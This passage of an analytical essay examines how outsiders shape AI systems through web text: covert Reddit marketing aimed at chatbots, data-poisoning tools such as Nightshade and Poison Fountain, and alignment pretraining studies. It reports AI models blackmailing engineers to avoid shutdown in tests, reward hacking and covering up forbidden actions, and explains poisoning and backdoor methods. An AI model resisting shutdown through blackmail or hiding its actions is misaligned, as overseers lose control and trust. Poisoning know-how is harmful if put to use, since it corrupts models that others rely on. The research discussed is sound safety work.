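The best-documented dispute over covert GEO concerns r/biohackers, a long-running subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and other ways people try to improve their bodies. In late May 2026 its moderators announced that they would stop accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Jason Koebler reported the story for the news site 404 Media on 3 June, in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026).

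Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and biohackers usually inject them. American regulators have approved some, including insulin and the GLP-1 drugs used for weight loss. Scientists have tested others only in animals, and people buy them on a grey market to build muscle, regrow hair or slow ageing. Interest had grown rapidly, and posts about peptides, many apparently written with AI, were overwhelming the forum. The moderators also believed that sellers were posting there to influence chatbots, writing that "Companies are using us for AEO."

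The moderators objected to staged conversations, but not to promotion itself. One said that brands had always recommended themselves in comment threads, and that it was fine if people then tried something new. In the staged threads the moderator described, an agency planned the conversation to get brand names into AI answers. Someone would ask a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserved the hype, and regular members would reply sincerely because they all had an opinion. Brand names then appeared among the replies as if by chance. The accounts looked like those of ordinary members, and some belonged to real people whom the brands were paying.

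The moderators tried Reddit's anti-spam tools and found them inadequate. They relied instead on their own sense of what looked wrong, but worried about punishing innocent members. So they confined both subjects to weekly "megathreads" (single large discussions). Members can still talk about peptides, though Koebler's article calls this a ban on new posts.

The moderators' greatest fear was that someone would get hurt. Teenagers were coming to the forum hoping to grow a few inches taller, and the moderators believed sellers were using AI manipulation to get them to buy. Reddit replied that its safety teams combine human reviewers with automated tools and have over two decades of experience. In July it announced that new AI systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. It was also removing almost two million fake votes a day, according to Social Media Today's *Reddit reports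 more than 23M daily spam views*.

The moderators later gave 404 Media an example. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After the thread attracted replies, the author added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. A moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written it and used bots for some of the comments.

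That remains a suspicion, as does much of the case. The coverage in PPC Land and elsewhere relies heavily on 404 Media's interviews, so it adds little independent confirmation. None of these reports includes a test of whether the posts changed what ChatGPT or Google says about peptides. The motive is also hard to prove, since a disguised advert can sell to the forum's own readers even if no chatbot repeats it. However, the moderators were well placed to recognize a campaign, and the trade they describe certainly exists. Advertising executives told the Financial Times that they post on Reddit to get into chatbots' answers, according to 9to5Mac.

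### Are truth and disclosure enough?

The obvious objection to covert posts is that they deceive people. Readers trust a stranger's comment about a skin spray because they think the stranger has nothing to gain. If a marketer wrote the Honeydew comment, it would mislead readers even if every fact in it were accurate. Forum members can look up the account's other posts, which is how they caught this one, but someone who gets the same recommendation from a chatbot may never see the account.

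Covert posts also create more work for volunteer moderators. Hal Triedman, a Cornell researcher interviewed in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, points out that AI search tools increasingly depend on these moderators' judgment. Reddit and the AI companies make money from forums that the volunteers keep usable. Honest businesses suffer too. Maya Adivi, who moderates r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands, although she would like to see more of them.

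Defenders reply that all publicity competes for attention. Goedecke compares writing for AI with SEO or appearing on podcasts, and few people object to authors promoting their books on podcasts. Mike Moschella, who works at a marketing and PR firm, says "you can't bullshit Reddit" and so hopes it will make brands more honest.

The comparison works for open publicity, because listeners know that the guest has a book to sell and can allow for it. They can't do that with a disguised advert. Moschella's optimism assumes that Reddit's users will spot such adverts, but some agencies charge to make sure that they don't. Advertising law has rules about hidden promotion, but the moral case against it seems strong enough without them.

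Disclosure can work. Moderators of r/indieheads, a subreddit about independent music, found four accounts that they believed secretly belonged to record labels. They then set up a scheme that lets labels take part if they identify themselves, and dozens have signed up. Fans can still talk to these labels and know when they are doing so.

Disclosure works less well when the reader is a machine. Text extraction could easily strip out a badge beside a username, and a record label's praise for its own band would then look like a fan's. Companies can reduce this risk by putting the disclosure in the sentence itself ("we make the Brindle, and it holds two litres"), but a chatbot may still repeat the claim without the disclosure.

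Honesty does not entitle a company to post wherever it likes. r/SkincareAddiction bars accounts affiliated with brands, even candid ones, and a subreddit for business software banned promotional posts in June 2026 after a flood of marketing, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*. Honest adverts still take up space and moderators' time, so the people who run a forum can reasonably refuse them.

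The hardest problem is volume. If writing is a kind of voting, as Gwern says, then a company that uses automated writers can vote thousands of times. Even if every page is true and carries the company's name, together they could make one firm's opinion look like a consensus. Competitors can publish too if they can afford it, but customers with honest complaints rarely hire an agency to publicize them.

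The thousand accurate pages about the Brindle are therefore fairly easy to defend if the manufacturer puts them on its own website, where readers can see who published them. Spreading them across a thousand seemingly unrelated sites would be deceptive, even though the pages are accurate. A model trained only on the extracted text might not be able to distinguish the two cases.

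## The case for spoiling scraped data as resistance

While marketers worry that AI systems will leave them out, many artists, programmers and website owners complain that AI companies took their work without asking or paying, and kept taking it after they objected. Some of them now try to spoil the data that crawlers collect.

People spoil scraped data for different reasons. A model trained on an illustrator's pictures may let anyone generate imitations of their style. In Britain, critics have described generative AI as "industrial scale theft" that threatens more than 2.4 million creative jobs, according to Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026). Owners of small websites pay for the bandwidth and computing power that crawlers use, and may get no readers in return. Other activists think AI itself is dangerous and want to hold it back, whoever owns the data.

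Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains why many artists consider this inadequate. Compliance is voluntary, and nobody outside a company can reliably check it. Large companies have promised to respect such requests, but smaller ones have little reason to. Artists also can't attach the request to copies of their pictures that other people post elsewhere. Lawsuits and regulation, meanwhile, move slowly.

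People have turned instead to tools with different purposes. Artists use Glaze to protect their own style from imitation. Site owners use "tarpits" such as Nepenthes and AI Labyrinth to waste a crawler's time. People use Nightshade and Poison Fountain to damage the models themselves.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, change pictures in ways that people barely notice. They work against text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures and generate pictures from descriptions.

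Imitators often fine-tune an existing model on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist. Glaze alters the pictures so that the model learns a different style from the one people see. Glaze works only if the artist has treated most of the pictures the imitator uses, and it has little effect on a model trained on millions of pictures.

Nightshade targets the original model, and so everyone who uses it. To spoil the word "dog", an artist starts with a real photograph of a dog and an accurate caption, and has an open model generate a typical picture of a cat. Software then adjusts the dog photograph until the model's feature extractor, the part that converts a picture into numbers, gives nearly the same numbers for it as for the cat picture. If *F* is the extractor, *x* the dog photograph and *a* the cat picture, the software looks for a change *δ* that minimizes the distance between *F*(*x* + *δ*) and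 *F*(*a*) while keeping the visible change below a fixed limit. People still see a dog, and the caption still fits, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when asked for dogs.

Spoiling a model's output for one concept takes few poisoned pictures because even a huge dataset contains relatively little about any one thing. Shan and colleagues found that in a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the concepts appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions each. They then continued training three well-known models, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pictures plus some poisoned ones, and trained a smaller model from scratch. With 50 poisoned pictures of a concept, the models drew it wrong 70–80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky". When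 the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL became worse at drawing almost anything.

But those 25,000 poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the new training material, a far larger share than artists could expect to reach on the open web. Poisoning even one common word could take a lot of work. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures on the same subject, averaging about 2% of them. About 0.1% of captions mention dogs, or 600,000 in a dataset of 600 million. If the same ratio holds at that size, artists would need to get at least 12,000 poisoned dog pictures into the finished dataset. That is too many for one illustrator but plausible for a large group, since people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. A rare style or subject would take far fewer.

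Shan and colleagues also tested several defences, assuming that the developer knew how Nightshade worked. A filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of crudely mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's. Replacing every caption with one written by software hardly helped, because the software still captioned an altered picture of a dog as a dog. None of the defences whose effect they measured reduced the attack's success rate by more than 6%.

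### Removing the protection

Later researchers had more success against these tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a system that relies on the added patterns being more regular than the pictures they alter. A neural network learns to reproduce the pattern without the picture. If it finds a strong enough pattern in a new image, the system marks the image as protected and subtracts the pattern. This worked on changes made by Glaze and changes like Nightshade's, even when an artist had combined several tools.

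Imitators may not need a special system. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to five ordinary image models with a short request to remove the noise. This defeated six protection schemes, including Mist, which has much the same purpose as Glaze. The ordinary models did better against Mist than LightShed did. The researchers then tried to design protection that would survive their method, and failed. They did not test Nightshade.

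Artists are at a permanent disadvantage because they can't improve the protection on a picture someone has already saved, while the copier can wait for a better tool to remove it. In *AI poisoning*, a Polish review of such methods, Wilkowski (2026) cites research in which even machine resizing could defeat the protection. Wilkowski also doubts that a tool developed against early versions of Stable Diffusion would work on newer systems such as GPT and Gemini.

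Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who finds Nightshade pictures and throws them away has done what some artists wanted, which is to leave their work out of training. The pictures then work as a "do not train" notice that developers ignore at the risk of damaging their models. Cleaning weakens this argument more than filtering does, because a developer who can remove the pattern can use the picture. But checking and cleaning billions of pictures takes a lot of computing power, so the tools may still make licensed pictures a little more attractive. They offer less protection against a single imitator, who needs to clean only 20 pictures.

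### Mazes for crawlers

A tarpit is meant to trap crawlers in made-up pages without altering anyone's work. A pseudonymous programmer released one called Nepenthes, after the carnivorous plant, in January 2025. It generates pages as a crawler requests them, links each one only to more generated pages, and serves them slowly. A badly designed crawler could stay stuck there indefinitely. Site owners can also fill the pages with babble, in the hope that some of it gets into training data.

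Large crawlers usually limit how much they take from one site, and filters like the Olmo team's are good at removing babble. The site's owner also pays for the computing power that generates the maze. Nepenthes's developer warned that the tool can't distinguish AI crawlers from search engine crawlers, so a site that uses it will probably disappear from search results. For a business that depends on visitors, the maze could easily do more harm than the scraping.

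Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, introduced a milder version called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. It uses links that human visitors don't see to lead crawlers that ignore a site owner's wishes into AI-written pages. Any visitor who follows several of these links is almost certainly a machine, so they also help Cloudflare recognize and block unwanted crawlers. The company filled the pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so AI Labyrinth wastes the crawler owner's time and money without making any model less accurate.

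### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. The organizers hope that models trained on this code will write worse programs. They are anonymous, but one of them told The Register that they work for major American AI companies, Futurism reported.

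Their website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The Register's source didn't think regulation could help, because the technology had already spread around the world. Anthropic's finding that 250 documents could poison a model inspired the project, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*.

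Poison Fountain's complaint is different from the artists'. It would remain even if AI companies licensed every picture and paid every programmer, which would settle most of the artists' case.

Code is a sensible target because developers value it highly, as the Olmo team's repeated use of it shows. Subtly faulty code looks much like good code, so the filters that catch babble may let it through. But developers can run a program to see whether it works, which they can't do with an essay or a painting. Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain has damaged a model.

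### How large a group has to be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how much influence a group gets from the share of data it controls. The researchers were thinking mainly of gig workers, who supply the data for the systems that rank them and could agree to change it together. Hardt and colleagues call the approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the workers are pursuing legitimate interests. But the method is close to planting a backdoor. Members of the group add a rare mark to their data and pair it with the result they want, so that the model learns to connect the two.

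Let *α* be the share of the data that the group controls, and *ξ* the share of ordinary data that carries the same mark by chance. If the company's system makes the best possible use of its data, adding the mark to a new item produces the desired result with probability *S*. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of related research, gives the guarantee as:

*S* ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*) / *α*) × *ξ*

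Suppose a freelancing site trains its system on 100,000 profiles, and 500 workers add an unusual mark to theirs and get the label "expert". Then *α* is 0.005. If one ordinary profile in 10,000 has the mark by chance, *ξ* is 0.0001. Multiplying (1 − *α*) / *α*, which is 199, by *ξ* gives about 0.02, so the system will label at least 98% of newly marked profiles "expert".

The mark appears on the profiles of 500 members and about 10 outsiders, so the system learns that marked profiles belong to experts. With 50 members the guarantee falls to 80%, and with 10 it disappears. It also disappears with 500 members if one ordinary profile in a hundred has the mark, because 995 marked outsiders then outnumber them. The formula gives a minimum, so a group may do better.

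Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times to identify workers' skills from their résumés on a freelancing site. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels, it needed fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés to control the model's answers. When it could change only the text, it needed about a tenth of the résumés that listed the target skill. Even then, it could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but not to the top.

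The theory is encouraging for people with a narrow aim. As with Nightshade, success depends on how much competing data there is on the same point, and a group can supply almost all the data containing a rare mark. The theory is much less encouraging for Poison Fountain, because ordinary requests for code contain no rare mark, so the faulty programs must compete with all the working ones in the training data. If the organizers added a secret mark, they would create a good backdoor but do little to hold back AI, because only people who used the mark would get bad code.

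Groups also have to recruit members. Making one Nightshade picture took about a minute and a half on a graphics card, and artists who make none still benefit if others scare scrapers away. Economists call this free-riding, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists it among the classic problems such groups face. In the model used by Hardt and colleagues, joining imposes a burden *c*, and non-members get a share *γ* of the benefit. A self-interested person gains by joining only when the group's success, *S*, is greater than *c* / (1 − *γ*). If the burden is a tenth of the value of complete success and non-members get 80% of the benefit, *S* must be above 0.1 / 0.2, or one half. The group therefore needs idealists or a sponsor until it is fairly successful.

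The members don't need to be alike, though. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studied two groups acting on a recommendation system and found that a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

### The president who did not die

The Reddit group r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Members post absurd claims, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup, to show how readily AI systems present nonsense as fact.

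Their favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after infecting President Trump, who then died as well. A site called WKNA49 published it in the style of a news report. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, told people that Trump had died on 7 June. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and corrected the answer.

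The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist retrieved the false report from the web, though many people took its answer as proof that the group had poisoned a model's training data. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organization's incident monitor, also blames poisoned training data. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages, writes an answer from them and links to one or two. This answer linked to the false report. The irrelevant story from Ohio also looks like something a search for a rabies death would find. Less than three weeks passed between the supposed death and the first reports of the error, which is very little time to train and release a model. Nobody seems to have published a test with search switched off, so training may have contributed,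 but retrieval is enough to explain the case.

The group achieved its stated aim of embarrassing an AI system, but it did no lasting damage, because a corrected search result leaves no trace in a model. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. Anyone who visits the group can see that, but a search tool can repeat a joke without its context as easily as it can repeat an advert without its disclosure. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same technique might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's point of view.

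### Sabotage as protest

Three other Monash academics make the moral case for data poisoning in the essay that Stuff republished from The Conversation. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to move to the back of the bus, and with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The philosopher John Rawls thought that civil disobedience could help stabilize a constitutional system, even though it is illegal by definition. The academics argue that poisoning data may be justified, even where it breaks the law, if governments let AI companies violate people's privacy, copyright and right to decent work. They consider the legal position of individuals unclear.

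Their two examples are very different, however. Parks acted openly and was arrested. Rawls also had in mind public acts by people who accept the legal consequences, because their openness shows that they are appealing to their fellow citizens' sense of justice. The organizers of Poison Fountain are more like the hotel workers, because they are anonymous and their method works only if nobody notices the faults. But hotel guests taste the salt at once and know that something is wrong, while a programmer who accepts faulty code from an assistant may never notice, and neither may the customers who rely on the program.

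The academics acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so making the systems less accurate could add to the harms that the protesters object to. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that the harm may fall on the wrong systems, the less carefully protected ones that hospitals, banks and government offices use. For example, an AI medical assistant might give good advice about everything except one disease. Small developers who download a ready-made dataset are also exposed, and they can't ask every artist in it for permission.

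Artists who use Glaze or Nightshade have a good answer to part of this objection, because they are changing their own pictures and a developer can avoid the damage by not using those pictures or by paying for clean ones. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, compares data poisoning with the jagged make-up that artists devised to confuse facial recognition cameras, and describes the poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. The comparison suits Glaze best, since Glaze protects the person who uses it and affects no one else. Nightshade can also affect people who use a model trained on the altered pictures, even though they had no say in how the developer got them.

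Poison Fountain's organizers can't use that defence, because they intend the damage. They could reply that a few bad programs matter little if AI threatens humanity, but that argument depends on the plan working. The companies closest to building dangerous systems also have the most money to spend on filtering and testing. Faulty code is therefore likely to slow them down less than it slows small developers and researchers, and may do more to widen their lead than to stop them.

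## The case for supplying text that makes AI behave well

Poison Fountain's organizers want to damage AI systems because they consider them dangerous. Some alignment researchers share that fear but want to use training data to make the systems behave better. They think a model learns how an AI behaves partly from what people have written about AI, so adding the right text could help.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy

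If a prompt includes "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a plan to shut the assistant down, a base model's continuation depends on how AIs behave in the texts it was trained on. AIs behave badly in many of those texts. Science fiction includes computers such as HAL 9000, which turns on its crew, and safety researchers have described at length how a real AI might deceive its developers.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worried that training a powerful model on a blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals could make the model more likely to adopt such goals. He also feared that such writing could make models better at getting around security and monitoring, which is a separate problem because it concerns what a model knows rather than how it tends to act.

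Turner wanted researchers to measure existing models and then compare remedies on small ones before asking a major developer to try them at full scale. He called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. One commenter on Turner's post suggested training a small, already trained model on gloomy documents to see whether it got worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that a better test would scatter "doom text" through the pretraining data.

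The Jones Foods accident had already shown that a model can pick up a role from documents about AI. But the documents in that case were transcripts that were unusually numerous and uniform, so they revealed little about how ordinary writing affects a model.

### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of the hypothesis, at Geodesic Research in Cambridge. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All four went through 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in a middle stage with longer and better documents. The main difference was what the data contained about AI:

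- The default model had ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and filled the gap by repeating other pages.
- The third model had ordinary web text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AIs misbehave.
- The fourth had ordinary web text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AIs behave well.

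The researchers then tested the models on 4,174scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals, or make it appear to follow those goals while secretly serving the AI's own. The misaligned action always gives the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

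Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million extra documents, including mock research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots. These documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios (64%), with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples for each. The remaining 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect carried over to new situations.

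The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers told the models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training, matched scenarios | Before post-training, unmatched scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
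| Ordinary, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and they worked almost as well on scenarios that no document had covered. Filtering helped much less. Tice and colleagues point out that the good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. The filtered model had hardly any examples of such decisions to learn from.

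The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is weaker than it looks. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, and neither the default model nor the one trained on bad examples was far from that. The default model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Because the researchers reversed the order of the options in half the tests, this tendency pushes a score towards 50% whatever the model has learned about AI.

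A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that bad examples can do harm. When the researchers saved the bad examples for a final billion tokens of training and made them half of that material, misaligned choices rose to 73.5% on the matched scenarios and 68% on the others, which is more than guessing can explain.

### What post-training changed

All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good examples still did better than the default, at 9% against 34%, and at 7% against 31% on the unmatched scenarios.

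Awkwardly, the model trained on bad examples ended at 21%, better than both the default and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily if a model learns early to recognize it clearly. Other researchers have reported something similar with toxic text. But this model's score had already begun to improve in the middle stage, while it was still training on bad examples, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

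Timing mattered here too. Models trained on the bad examples only in the middle stage or at the very end still made misaligned choices 42–43% of the time after post-training, a higher rate than the default. The simple version of Turner's hypothesis, that more gloomy text makes a worse assistant, didn't hold up, but bad text late in training did cause lasting damage.

Adding about 500 million tokens of good text at the end of training produced the same 9% after post-training as spreading roughly ten times that amount throughout. Developers can therefore train an existing base model further on such text instead of paying to pretrain a new one.

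The models trained with good examples scored somewhat lower on tests of ability. Their average scores on seven standard tests were between 45% and 47%, compared with 49% for the default model. On a set of easy science questions, the model that had good examples throughout training scored 74%, compared with 85% for the default model. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

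### Small models and matching documents

These models are much less capable than commercial ones, and picking one of two letters is much easier than working for hours on a task with real tools. A model might pick the right letter and still behave badly when nobody has listed its options. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily.

Another worry is that the good examples worked because they resembled the test. Even the unmatched scenarios came from AI safety writing and posed the same sort of dilemma. The researchers also tried classic novels rewritten to include kind AIs, including one in which Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous being in many times and places. These were less similar to the test, and neither collection worked nearly as well. Tice and colleagues admit that resemblance to the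 test may be the main reason the good examples worked. But the stories may also have worked less well because much of their text is plot and scenery, or because a small model failed to apply their lessons elsewhere.

Ordinary models also do well on this test. With the same "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. These models are more capable and had different post-training, so the comparison is rough. But adding good examples improved a weak baseline to about the level that good conventional training reaches without them. Nobody has yet shown how much the examples would improve a model that already has that training.

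Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. More targeted documents may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by Anthropic researchers on reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned to do this became misaligned more broadly. This broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad.

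### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has tried similar methods on much larger models. In 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including the Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behavior mostly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats, while in the tests the model was using tools and acting on its own. Where the training offered no guidance, the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably in large part from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

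Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations like the tests reduced its average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%.

The researchers then achieved the same improvement with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations look much less like the tests, in which the AI faces the dilemma, yet the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

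In the experiment closest to Turner's idea, Anthropic trained models on synthetic texts about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, instead of on conversations. Together these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a reasonable boundary, with narration explaining its decisions. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues had not tested.

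Stories therefore helped Anthropic but did little for the smaller models in Cambridge. Model size, the narration, or Anthropic's use of direct descriptions of Claude's character alongside the stories could explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of a story matter. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not fully taught them to treat "you" as Claude.

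Claude Opus 4.5, which had this kind of training, scored zero on the blackmail tests, but its developers warn that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is also cautious. In the team's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

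The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training data transferred badly, and recommend the few kinds that did better. But Lindsey's remark is a good reason not to assume that a model that has stopped blackmailing fictional engineers will also behave well when it is used in a power station.

Anthropic evidently still thinks the approach is worth pursuing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and is improving its pretraining data for alignment, among other safety work.

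### Who chooses the values?

A method that can make a model more honest can presumably give it other values too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by first training two copies of a model on different documents. One copy's documents explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by a belief in affordable products, while the other's explained them by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

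Someone who inspected only the cheese conversations could not have known that the two models would differ on politics. The same method helped reduce misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. But whoever writes the explanatory documents strongly influences what the model learns from the training data that follows.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use such techniques to instil their own values, but reply that the same is true of post-training. They leave open which values an AI should have, though others have already made choices. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, for example, uses this kind of training to instil concern for animals, which many people share but weigh very differently against human interests.

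Anthropic says in its announcement of Claude's constitution that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *AI's Moral Compass*, objects that the constitution's mostly agnostic or atheist creators built in liberal assumptions, for example by favouring structural explanations of poverty. The author would prefer the Catechism of the Catholic Church. Many people would object to that too, which lends some support to the underlying complaint that one company is deciding its model's values for everyone who uses it.

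Web text is full of values, and developers already decide which pages to keep and repeat, so leaving the training data alone wouldn't produce a neutral model. But the web has millions of authors, while a constitution for an AI has only a handful. The case for adding text is therefore strongest where people of very different convictions agree, such as that an AI shouldn't blackmail its operators or lie to the people who oversee it. It is weaker on economics, religion or the treatment of animals, where users have good reason to want a model that can explain several views.

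Openness also matters. The Catholic critic could object because Anthropic had published its constitution. If campaigners quietly spread a million documents about their cause across the web, neither users nor developers would know what to object to. The campaigners' values might be excellent, but they would be using the same method as a propagandist and would be just as hard to hold to account.

### Does public writing still matter?

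Volunteers who write stories about good AIs for the web may be wasting their time if developers can generate millions of such documents. In a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's, matching the 1% share of good examples would take 59 billion tokens, or about 590,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. It is still unknown whether a model needs a fixed share or only a fixed number of documents.

Developers can also choose when to train the model on the text. The 500 million tokens that worked well at the end of training equal only 5,000 such novels, which is how many Scott Alexander imagined a determined writer mass-producing. If the same novels were scattered across Olmo 3's pretraining data, they would make up less than 0.01% of the total, and curation might remove many of them.

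But public writing still matters because a model falls back on it when its developers have overlooked something, which Kutasov and colleagues think happened with the Claude 4 models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic worries this background could become more harmful as models improve. Once a model begins to treat itself as a superhuman AI, it will draw on stories about superhuman AIs, which tend to be much darker than stories about helpful assistants.

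Outsiders can also give their text directly to developers. A group called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of their experiments. Supplying text this way doesn't depend on a crawler collecting it. It also avoids most of the ethical difficulty, because the developer knows what the text is for and can test it before using it.

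### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

If Turner's hypothesis is right, safety researchers' warnings could contribute to the behavior they warn about. A commenter on Turner's post expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculates about bad AIs. Another thought that websites that discuss misalignment should try to keep scrapers from collecting the text.

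The experiments don't support a general silence about bad AI behaviour. In the Cambridge study, bad examples spread throughout training did no lasting harm, and the best results came from documents that discussed bad behaviour openly and explained why an AI should avoid it. A commenter pointed out that one person's silence would have almost no effect among trillions of tokens. But that silence could do real harm if it kept the public or a government from learning about a danger in time to act.

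The responsibility fits developers better because they decide what goes into their training data and in what order. They can add good examples or leave out the most harmful documents. The discussion under Turner's post also mentions two methods that keep those documents in the data. Conditional pretraining labels documents as good or bad examples, so developers can later ask the model for the good kind. Gradient routing confines what a model learns from certain documents to particular parameters, which developers can then switch off.

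The case for restricting technical details is stronger. A precise description of how a company monitors its model's reasoning could help the model recognize when it is being watched, and Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be necessary for text of that kind. Once such details are public, asking crawlers to skip the pages won't keep out every copy, so developers would still need to filter their own data.

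## Can outsiders get text into a training corpus?

Anyone who wants to change a model through pretraining, whether to sell products, sabotage AI or improve the model's character, first has to get crawlers to collect their text and filters to keep it. Much of the research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could do this and identifies two weaknesses in the way people share datasets.

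### Buying lapsed domains

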